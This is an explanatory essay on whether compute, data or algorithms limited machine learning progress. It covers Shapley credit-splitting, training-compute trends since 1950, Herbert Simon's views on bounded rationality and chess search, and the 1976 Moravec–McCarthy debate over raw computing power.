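# What Limited Progress in Machine Learning: Compute, Data or Algorithms?

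## What it means for compute, data or algorithms to limit progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples, instead of following steps written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all rely on it. The field goes back to about 1950, but most of its best-known successes came after 2010. Some researchers blame the delay on slow computers, while others blame a shortage of examples to learn from or a lack of the right ideas. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names the same three factors (compute, data and algorithmic advances) as fundamental to the field's progress.

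### A program that names birds

Suppose somebody wants a program that names the bird in a photograph. The data are photographs labelled with the bird's name. Our World in Data (2026), a website that publishes research data, counts each different photograph once, so a hundred of them make a dataset of 100, however often the program goes back over them. Text is usually counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025).

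The algorithm is the method of learning. In most modern systems, it starts with a long formula, such as one that turns the numbers in a digital photograph into a score for each species. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data compares to knobs. Their initial values are arbitrary, so the first answers are useless. The computer runs a photograph through the formula, compares the answer with the correct name, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this process many times, moving from one photograph to the next. A model is the formula with the parameter values that result from training.

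Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The "FLOP per second" on a chip's data sheet is a speed rather than an amount. More photographs require more arithmetic, and so does a more complex formula, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) points out, so the three inputs are not independent.

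*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages in training today's language models, the systems behind chatbots. Pretraining fits the model to a mass of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Researchers measure the results with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring. For the bird program, the benchmark might be a hundred photographs kept out of training, scored by how many birds the program names correctly.

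Everything above describes statistical learning, in which somebody chooses a formula and the examples determine its parameters. A programmer with a good field guide might instead write rules, such as "if the breast is red and the back is brown, answer robin". This is symbolic AI, in which a program reasons with explicit symbols and rules that people supply. It needs few photographs, and anyone can read the rules and see why the program answered as it did. But somebody has to know the rules and specify how to recognise a red breast in a grid of numbers, even when the bird is in shade or seen from behind. A larger computer can't correct a wrong rule, though symbolic programs can use a lot of compute when they search through many combinations of rules or moves.

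Many systems combined hand-designed and learned parts. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, a short essay by a machine learning researcher, describes the typical system of the 2000s as a hand-designed stage that extracted useful features from an image or a sound, followed by a simple model that learned from those features. On this account, the quality of the hand-designed stage limited how well the whole system worked.

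### Scarcity, growth and credit

People who argue about what limited machine learning are often answering different questions. Some ask which input was the limiting one, meaning the input that would have raised performance most if researchers had had more of it at a given time while the others stayed fixed. Others ask which input increased most over some period, and some ask how much of an improvement to attribute to each input.

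A person could name data, algorithms or compute without contradiction, depending on whether they mean what was scarce, what deserves credit for progress or what grew most. According to *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, the main bottleneck of the 2010s was labelled data, examples to which a person had attached the right answer. Researchers got past it by switching to self-supervised training rather than by labelling vastly more. In self-supervised training, a model predicts one part of its data from another, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label anything. If that is right, the scarce input was data, and much of the credit belongs to an algorithm. The essay is one researcher's sketch and contains no measurements, so it does not settle what was scarce. Compute grew most. According to figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main database of AI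 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) used about 1.2 million times as much training compute as its GPT-1 (2018), and a dataset about 4,900 times as large.

A huge increase in one input can account for only a modest part of progress if each further unit helps less than the one before. In Epoch AI's table of models, AlexNet, a landmark image recognition program of 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and CoCa, an image model of 2022, took 7.3 × 10²², more than 150,000 times as much. Yet *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes only about 30% to 55% of the improvement in image classification to compute, and about as much to better algorithms.

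### Complements, and how to split a joint gain

Credit for progress is hard to divide among compute, data and algorithms because they are complements, meaning that each makes the others more useful. A million bird photographs are little use to a computer that can process only a thousand of them. Our World in Data reported in January 2025 that the largest public collections of text were about ten times bigger than what most models used, but that models could not make use of the rest without more compute and more parameters. Similarly, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of what researchers had measured as algorithmic progress depends on the amount of compute used.

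(For a fixed target the inputs can also replace each other. If all anyone wants is 60 birds out of 100, a better method gets there with fewer operations. Some researchers use this to put ideas on the same scale as hardware, and call the amount of compute that a new method stands in for its compute-equivalent gain.)

Suppose the bird program scores 60. Running the old algorithm with more compute would add 4 points, and running a better algorithm with the old compute would add 1. Making both changes would add 9, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate gains. It is unclear how much of those extra 4 points to credit to compute and how much to the algorithm.

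The usual method in this literature is a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit for progress among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's contribution over all the orders.

| Order of arrival | Points added by compute | Points added by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 4 | 5 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3 |

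Adding compute first raises the score from 60 to 64, and adding the algorithm then raises it to 69. Adding the algorithm first raises the score from 60 to 61, and adding compute then raises it by the remaining 8 points. Averaged over the two orders, compute's credit is (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points and the algorithm's is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Each input's credit equals its gain alone plus half of the 4 points that require both. With three inputs, the average is over six orders.

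The equal sharing is a convention. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the method in 1953, proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable inputs receive equal shares. These conditions concern fairness, not how a technology developed. The inputs arrived in a particular order, and a historian who followed that order could reasonably divide the credit differently. If fast computers came first, the historian would credit compute with 4 points and the algorithm with 5, which would reverse the ranking.

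The split also does not identify the limiting input. Suppose again that the fast computers came first and the better algorithm ten years later. For those ten years an idea worth 5 points was missing, yet compute still gets twice as much credit as the algorithm in the final split. Whether the algorithm was the limiting input in that decade depends on how much a further increase in compute would have added, which the table does not show. The shares also depend on the size of the compute increase being considered, since a doubling would not earn the same credit as a thousandfold rise.

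Published decompositions have the same limits, and it matters what each one divides. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses Shapley values because the coefficients of its nonlinear model of error don't give the shares directly; the results held up when the calculation used a different scale for accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports what it describes as a weak finding that compute has mattered more than algorithms since 2014. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) instead applies the arithmetic to differences in score among 793 language models.

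### Training compute since 1950

Compute is better documented than data or algorithms, which is one reason it features so prominently in the debate. The records begin with Theseus, a robotic mouse built by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950 that could remember its way through a maze. Visual Capitalist, using Epoch AI's data, lists Theseus's training compute as 40 FLOP. This figure is rough, because Theseus stored its route in relay switches and did no floating-point arithmetic.

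| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Theseus, maze-solving mouse | 40 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, image recognition | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2020 | GPT-3, language model | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2023 | GPT-4, language model | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | Grok 4, language model | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, language model | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

Training compute doubled about 84 times from the top of the table to the bottom, at an uneven pace. Sevilla and colleagues found that between 1952 and 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, although this estimate rests on only 19 systems. That is close to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, so the growth in training compute roughly matched the improvement in chips. After 2010 the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015 companies also began to train models with 10 to 100 times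 the compute of other models of the time, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, although Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these large models form a separate trend.

Two OpenAI researchers had earlier estimated that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that this estimate used about 15 systems, and that roughly ten times as many data points gave a slower rate. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that training compute for all notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

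Most of the increase in training compute since 2010 comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and AI chips' performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which multiply to roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. Before 2010, compute grew whether or not machine learning used it. Since then, its growth has been partly a result of machine learning's success, because companies buy more of an input that seems to be working. They also buy more compute because it is for sale, unlike a missing idea. Fast growth in compute is therefore poor evidence that a shortage of it had been limiting progress.

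The individual figures are also rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, when a developer does not report a number, Epoch AI counts operations from the model's design or works from the hardware and training time. Its 90% error bounds range from a factor of 3 either way for the best cases to a factor of 31 for the speculative ones. Some estimates are based on a model's benchmark scores, so they can't be used to show that compute improves those scores, because they already assume it does. Our World in Data also notes that about half of the notable models have no figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

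A statement from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that outside estimates of compute may be too high. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The statement doesn't establish that better algorithms or data made up the difference, because it covers only most of the models. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that the strongest Claude models could still have used more.

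Training compute is also an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's 2022 study counts only the final training run, because researchers seldom report the compute they used for experiments and false starts. It also omits the compute a model uses to answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists using more compute at that stage among the techniques increasingly responsible for recent gains.

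### The counterfactual test

To find out which input was scarce, we can ask what would have been different if researchers at the time had been given more of one input while the other two did not change. The same test applies to each case, from chess programs to chatbots.

A programmer writing the bird program in 1995 might have had 200 scanned photographs and a desktop computer. With a modern data centre, the program would fit those 200 photographs perfectly but fail on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. If the programmer instead had ten million labelled photographs, the desktop computer could not get through them in any useful time. A modern algorithm alone would run into both problems. In a case like this, a combination of inputs limits progress, rather than any single one.

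The answer also depends on how much extra compute we imagine researchers having. A richer laboratory at the time might have had ten times as much, but not a million times as much, so a conclusion that depends on a millionfold increase is of little use for understanding the choices researchers actually faced. Faster machines also let researchers try more ideas. Holding the algorithm fixed isolates the direct effect of compute, so any better algorithms that the extra experiments would have produced need to be counted separately.

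The best evidence for such a counterfactual comes from experiments that come close to running it, such as running an old program on a new computer, running a new method on an old computer, or training one method on datasets of several sizes. Scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, come from experiments of this last kind. Statistics on historical models are weaker evidence, because compute, data and parameters mostly rose together and their effects are hard to separate. The recollections of people who were there are biased towards compute, because researchers who are short of computing time notice the queue for the machine every day but are unaware of ideas that nobody has had yet.

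## Herbert Simon on the limits of computation

Herbert Simon worked on AI from its beginnings, and his recollections run against that bias. He thought slow computers had delayed the field's products but not its ideas. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics and also taught computer science and psychology at Carnegie Mellon. In 1955 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw began work on Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. By then he had spent years on a theory of how people decide when they can't work everything out, and he came to think computers were in much the same position. Neither a person nor a machine can examine every possibility in a hard problem, so a lot depends on knowing where to look. If that is right, better ideas should help AI more than faster machines.

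### Choosing without working everything out

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows the available options and their consequences, ranks every outcome, and calculates which option leads to the best one. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory based on the information and computing capacity that people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he gave the theory that name in 1957.

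The older theory ignores the effort that thinking takes. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the statistician Leonard Savage noted that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Simon instead treated limited computing capacity as a fact about the decision-maker, like an animal's top running speed.

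Simon later separated two meanings of "rational" in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the person's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational if the person reached it by a sensible method. Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that procedural rationality better expresses Simon's own view, and that "bounded rationality" was mainly a criticism of other people's views.

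Simon's example was the travelling-salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of how to find good solutions with an acceptable amount of computation.

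Simon also thought that limits make a mind possible to study. Nearly everyone offered a choice between a quarter and a dime takes the quarter, so you learn nothing about how they think. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first edition 1969), he argued that when behaviour fits its environment perfectly, we learn from it only what the environment requires, and that we can see how the mind works where the fit is imperfect. The limits were therefore a large part of his subject, and he had no particular wish to see faster machines remove them.

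### Selling a house

Simon's alternative to finding the best option was satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. His 1955 paper illustrates it with a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The example below applies his method to invented numbers.

Suppose the seller has four days. One offer arrives each day, and the seller must take it or refuse it before seeing the next. Each offer is equally likely to be $10,000, $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. On the fourth day the seller has to take that day's offer.

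The seller can find the best rule by working backwards. An offer on day 4 averages $14,000, so on day 3 the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who reaches day 3 and follows that rule can expect an average of (14 + 14 + 14 + 16 + 18)/5 = 15.2 thousand dollars, so $15,200 is the lowest price worth taking on day 2. Repeating this step gives $15,920 for day 1. Simon proved in an appendix that, in general, the right acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect from refusing that day's offer and following the best rule afterwards.

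A satisficing seller doesn't know the probabilities and doesn't work backwards. This seller starts by asking $18,000 and comes down by $1,000 after each day without a sale. If the first three offers are $14,000, $12,000 and $16,000, the seller refuses the first two and accepts $16,000 on day 3.

| Day | Lowest price the best rule accepts | Lowest price the satisficer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,920 | $18,000 |
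| 2 | $15,200 | $17,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| 4 | anything | anything |
| Average sale price | $16,352 | $16,208 |

The rule of thumb costs the seller $144 on average, less than 1% of the price. It would do much worse from a bad starting point. A seller who began at $30,000 and came down at the same rate would refuse every offer until day 4 and get $14,000 on average.

Simon borrowed a term from psychology, aspiration level, for the line between acceptable and unacceptable options. He suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so even an over-ambitious search comes to an end. A more persistent person might keep the same standard and look for more options instead.

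A faster computer would do very little for this seller, because the arithmetic is easy. The seller lacks the probabilities and would have to watch more sales to get them. Simon's definition covers limited information as well as limited computing, and the two are easy to confuse. He described an experiment in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Always guessing the more common symbol is right 70% of the time. Most people guessed it about 70% of the time, as if they were following a pattern, which is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The better strategy takes less thought, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why people didn't use it.

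### A million branches and a hundred

In chess, both players know the rules and can see the whole board, so the difficulty is almost purely computational. In a 1985 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence: Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰. A computer that played a billion billion of them every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

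In 1955 Simon estimated that sixteen moves of chess, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways, which implies roughly 32 legal moves per turn. He then took two positions from the middle of a game and tried to choose a move as a satisficer would. He picked out moves that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, considered the opponent's replies, and dropped a move if a reply spoiled it. He examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This was a rough test, since it used only two positions with Simon himself as the player, and he did not report how good the chosen moves were.

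Better evidence came from studies of strong chess players, which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot pioneered. These players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983), a magazine report of a talk by Simon, gives his figures for computers as tens of thousands of branches for a home computer and half a million to a million for the best programs. By 1985 Simon put the best programs at a million or several million branches and rated them at master level. He said that human masters and grandmasters did as well or better.

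Simon argued that strong chess players rely on recognising familiar patterns. He thought a grandmaster knew at least 50,000 patterns of pieces and associated each with an idea about what to do. On seeing an open file (a column with no pawns), for instance, a player thinks of putting a rook there. When experimenters showed a grandmaster a position from a real game for ten seconds, the grandmaster could put back 23 or more of the 25 pieces from memory. A good amateur managed six or seven. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, both managed about six, so grandmasters don't have unusually good visual memories in general. The experiment is clear evidence that grandmasters store patterns, but it tested memory for positions rather than choice of moves, so it doesn't show how much of their strength comes from those patterns.

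In the mid-1970s, Simon and Newell concluded from cases like this that intelligence lies in selective search, or choosing well what to try next. Their reasoning was that solving a problem means generating possible solutions and testing them, and no person or machine can generate them all. They saw a long search as a sign of missing knowledge, not of intelligence, and warned against relying on even the fastest computers to make up for ignorance.

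They liked a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to decide whether 31 tiles, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares exactly. A computer could try one arrangement after another. But each tile covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the tiles can't cover the unequal numbers of black and white squares that remain. The same argument would work just as quickly on a much larger board, where trying every arrangement would be hopeless.

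### What Simon said about hardware

Simon gave the 1985 lecture twice, at the Naval War College on March 19 and at the Naval Postgraduate School on March 28. He wanted to explain why a thirty-year-old field had so few practical applications.

He did blame computers for part of the delay. Expert systems, programs that perform a professional task such as medical diagnosis using a large store of knowledge, were not realistic until megabyte memories became common and cheap. In 1960 a researcher named Clarkson had shown that a program could choose an investment portfolio much as a bank's investment officer did, but nobody at the time could have built a version for everyday use. In the 1983 talk that Staples reported, Simon said computing had only become cheap enough in the previous five or ten years to make many AI schemes cost-effective.

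Simon told the naval officers, however, that conceptual growth had been "limited mainly by the imaginations of the researchers". He did not think supercomputers or parallel machines would be critical to it, and the main programming tools had been available for years. He also blamed scepticism, which had made research harder to fund, put off able graduate students and drawn researchers into arguments when they could have been writing programs.

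He had long held something like this view. In a 1957 address, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell declared that any large, fast computer could already be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. They also predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In the mid-1970s they gave computing power more weight. They expected the pace of progress over the next quarter of a century to depend on the amount of computing power and, probably more important, the number of talented young people who joined the field.

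One of Simon's own programs seems to support him. BACON, which he wrote with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, looked for laws in tables of numbers using a few rules of thumb, such as checking whether some combination of two quantities stays constant. It took less than a minute to find Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it. The law says that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the time. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

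If a 1980s computer could do this in a minute, speed was hardly the obstacle. But the historian Lorraine Daston, in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015), objects that BACON started from selected and cleaned-up data, while Kepler had to stumble towards the discovery without that help. *Review of Machine Learning*, a review of the 1983 book that included a chapter on BACON, similarly argues that deciding what to measure is the harder problem and that the program did not address it. BACON therefore shows that a small computer was enough for the part of discovery that remained after people had done most of the selecting.

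Simon offered no measurements for his claim about imagination, and his experience could have misled him. If slow machines keep researchers from running the experiments that would have suggested an idea, the missing idea looks like a failure of imagination. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because he and Newell described AI as an experimental science whose general techniques had emerged from building programs and seeing how they behaved.

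Simon made an exception for recognising patterns in sights and sounds, where he said faster and more parallel machines might be critical after all. He pointed out that evolution had taken some 400 million years to refine the senses of mammals, and that the retina does many computations at once. The parts of the brain behind abstract thought are much younger, and he described them as slow, doing one thing at a time. He thought this was why professors were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers. Speech and image recognition later produced some of machine learning's biggest successes, so his exception covers a large part of the field's history.

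It may also affect more of his theory than he allowed. By his own account, recognition is central to a grandmaster's skill. Simon thought of the 50,000 chess patterns as symbols with instructions attached, which an ordinary computer could store and look up, but somebody would still have to supply them.

### Should machines learn?

A programmer who spent an hour on each of those 50,000 patterns would need about 25 years of full-time work, assuming a grandmaster could describe them all. The computer could instead learn the patterns from games, but in 1983 Simon published a chapter questioning whether that was worth doing.

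The computer scientist Paul Scott restated Simon's argument in *Learning* (1983) before replying to it at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Scott's account, Simon argued that people learn slowly and take a long time to pass on their expertise. Every new doctor, for example, has to go through medical school. But once one computer has the knowledge, anybody can copy it to a thousand others. Simon therefore questioned why computers should acquire knowledge in such a tedious way when people could program it in directly.

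Scott answered that the argument assumes programming the knowledge in is easier, and often it isn't. Building an expert system took at least two people, a specialist in the subject and a programmer who tried to extract the specialist's rules. The work was laborious, and experts can't consciously examine much of what they know. A chess grandmaster can describe a general approach but can't write a procedure that would reproduce their play. Students nevertheless become experts, even under poor teachers, by working through problems and forming concepts that nobody has explained to them. If students didn't form these concepts themselves, Scott wrote, programming a computer to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course.

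In Scott's view, copying does not remove the need for learning, because only learning creates new knowledge. Copying makes learning more worthwhile, since one machine can do the slow learning and every other machine can copy the result.

The two also disagreed about what learning is. Simon defined it as a change in a system that lets it do better the next time it faces the same kind of task. Scott replied that a new razor blade gives a better shave, though nobody has learned anything. He preferred to call learning "the organization of experience", which makes it depend on what a system has encountered. He cited the draughts program that Arthur Samuel developed at IBM in the 1950s, which played worse against strong opponents after practising against weak ones. Simon's definition implied that the program had both learned and failed to learn, while Scott's implied that it had learned from the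 wrong experience.

Samuel's program is also a good early example of computing power replacing some of a programmer's work. It judged positions with more than thirty measures and adjusted the weight on each. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that by 1959 computers had become fast enough to do some of this fine-tuning, which Samuel had been doing by hand since 1952.

Scott was right about the main point, though he couldn't show it then. He didn't estimate how many examples or how much computing a learning machine would need, and he accepted that it might take as long to learn as a person does. He also thought it sensible to program in as much knowledge as possible at the start, but didn't say which kinds of knowledge are hard to write down.

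Simon was less hostile to learning than his question suggests. *Review of Machine Learning* reports that in the same chapter he called for more research on human learning, including why it takes so long. His 1985 lecture describes programs that learned to solve simple equations from worked examples. Scott notes that Simon also accepted that learning would be necessary for a system so complex that nobody could modify it directly, even if they knew what changes it needed. Modern language models are such systems, since no programmer could set their billions of parameters by hand.

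### If no computer can search everything, does speed matter?

Simon was right that no computer will ever play through 10¹²⁰ games of chess. But even a partial search can improve a program's play, so faster computers can bring progress without better rules of thumb.

If a program can score any option from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly over that range, it can try options at random and keep the best. With n tries, the best score averages 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 for one try, 90 for nine and 99 for ninety-nine. The formula does not include the total number of options, so the average is the same for a million options as for 10¹²⁰. Each additional point takes more tries than the last, but more computing keeps raising the average.

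Other problems have far fewer acceptable answers. If only one option in a trillion works, a program that tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a machine ten times faster raises that to one in a hundred thousand. Proving theorems, the task of Logic Theorist, is closer to this case, because a proof with a gap in it is invalid. Theorem-proving programs of the period kept searching unproductively until researchers made them more selective. Simon's conclusion fits problems of this kind well, but it fits chess less well, since a move can be decent without being the best.

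Simon's own figures show that speed could substitute for knowledge. In the 1985 lecture he remarked that chess programs were "trading off computer speed" against their limited knowledge of the game. A program that examined a million branches played at about the level of a human master who examined a hundred. Very roughly, the master's knowledge made up for a 10,000-fold difference in computing. If computers double in speed every two years, a gain of that size takes about thirteen doublings, or 27 years, which is far less than the time needed to search 10¹²⁰ games.

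The best option can sometimes be found even when there are too many to check. Simon thought that travelling-salesman problems of "any size and complexity" would be beyond any future computer. In 2006 a group of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. They needed both more than a century of processor time and mathematics that ruled out huge numbers of routes without examining them.

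Learning weakens the inference further. Simon contrasted searching quickly with knowing where to look, and assumed that this knowledge would mostly come from people. But when a program learns from examples, as Samuel's did, computing power can produce some of that knowledge, so a faster machine improves both the speed of the search and the knowledge that guides it.

There is still a good case for Simon, at least for the period he was describing, because early chess programmers had more to gain from a good idea than from the faster computers they could hope for. A laboratory in 1960 might have hoped for a computer ten times faster. With 32 legal moves per turn, that would have let a program that examined every move look only two-thirds of a move further ahead. Around 1958, chess programmers began to use alpha-beta pruning, a method of skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move.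 In the best case, it doubles how far ahead a program can look for the same amount of work. For a program that could previously look four moves ahead, this is equivalent to a computer a million times faster.

Simon also meant something different by progress than most people who now argue about computing power. He told the naval officers he thought the biggest payoff from AI and the study of the mind would be a better understanding of how people think and learn. A program that examines a million branches may win games, but it is a poor model of a person who examines a hundred, and a faster computer makes it a worse model by letting it examine even more.

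## The 1976 dispute between Hans Moravec and John McCarthy over computing power

In 1976 Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, writing programs to steer a cart by television camera. He had come to believe that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for the job. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, disagreed. According to a passage by Moravec that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

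No such machine existed thirteen years later, when Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that computers were about a million times too weak and that this shortage was distorting the whole field's work. He dated the essay May 12, and the file containing McCarthy's comments is dated May 29. Both men were still defending their positions about thirty years later.

### Enough power to fly

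Moravec compared AI to flight, with computing power in the role of engine power. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and animals show the same for intelligence. Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from vertebrates (one in a Jacques Cousteau film worked out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside), so Moravec thought intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed. Flying with a weak engine is extremely difficult, but with enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly". He argued that engineers could work out the details of lift and turbulence later, by studying bad aeroplanes that already flew.

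Moravec concluded that AI researchers already knew how to solve most of the field's problems by brute force, using huge amounts of calculation, but lacked the machines to do it. In his view, they were spending their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. He also concluded that faster computers would let researchers try out rival methods and see which worked, and that the improved programs would help them write better ones.

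The history of flight supports experimentation more than brute force. Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane had an engine of about 50 horsepower and fell into the Potomac in 1903. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after years of testing gliders and wing shapes.

### A computer 1.6 million times too slow

The laboratory used a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time. To compare it with human vision, Moravec counted simple operations on an image, such as bringing out edges by subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding points from the brightness of each point.

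The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as an image of a million pixels. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that each image goes through a thousand operations. The eye takes in about ten images a second. He therefore estimated that human vision performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

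The PDP-10 took ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or about a sixteenth of a million pixels. A million pixels would take 160 seconds. The computer would thus need 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds, or about eighteen days, to match one second of human vision. Moravec then acknowledged that a clever program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and cut the ratio from 1.6 million to 100,000.

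Moravec made a second estimate for the whole brain, assuming 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 trillion bits of information a second. For the PDP-10, he counted the different instructions it could carry out in a millionth of a second and got 27 million bits a second, which he reduced to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain is 1.5 million times as powerful as the PDP-10 by the first figure and 4.7 million times by the second, though Moravec gave the ratio as about a million.

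Both estimates assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently, and both depend on how people program the computer. Moravec's vision figure was for hand-written machine code. He estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, a more convenient language invented by McCarthy, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers. He also thought that far fewer would be needed if PDP-10s were taken apart and rewired for the task. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of Moravec (1976), adds "perhaps only one!" If better design could reduce the number of computers that much, the shortfall was partly a lack of ideas.

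Moravec expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. He thought the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986, which would put human-level performance within reach.

### McCarthy's comments

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) replied that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He called the statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false".

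McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power. This is consistent with his other claims, because a program good enough for a slow computer could exist but be so hard to find that people would reach AI sooner with a fast one. He was mostly discussing whether AI was possible on a slow computer, while Moravec was discussing the quickest way to achieve it.

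McCarthy's comments seem to have had some effect on Moravec, though not on the main point. Moravec had written that humans are probably not the most individually intelligent animal, and McCarthy replied that they probably are. In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) softened his "probably" to "perhaps" but kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word.

### Two days on one picture

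McCarthy proposed a way to check the brute-force claim. If human vision puts each image through a thousand operations, and the PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, the computer should fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force was enough, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

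The reasoning is good, because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one running the same program, only later. If anyone had known which thousand operations to apply, they could have run the program over a long weekend and shown the result. Nobody did, which is strong evidence against Moravec's claim that the solutions were known. Moravec later used the same kind of reasoning in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he estimated the computing power needed to pick out objects in a cluttered scene, based on programs that took about an hour to do it on slow machines.

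A million-pixel picture in shades of grey would fill most of the PDP-10's main memory, which held about 9.4 million bits. Moravec had noted that his figure of 160 seconds assumed the picture would fit.

A more serious problem is that McCarthy's test covers only the running of a finished program, and finding that program takes many runs. In the 1978 revision of *Today's Computers*, Moravec described this process for the cart. His program took several minutes to process each camera frame, and he often needed tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. He left many promising ideas untried because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, making each test take days or weeks. A researcher who needed a thousand runs to get McCarthy's 44-hour program right would have waited five years for the results, compared with less than three minutes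 on a computer a million times faster.
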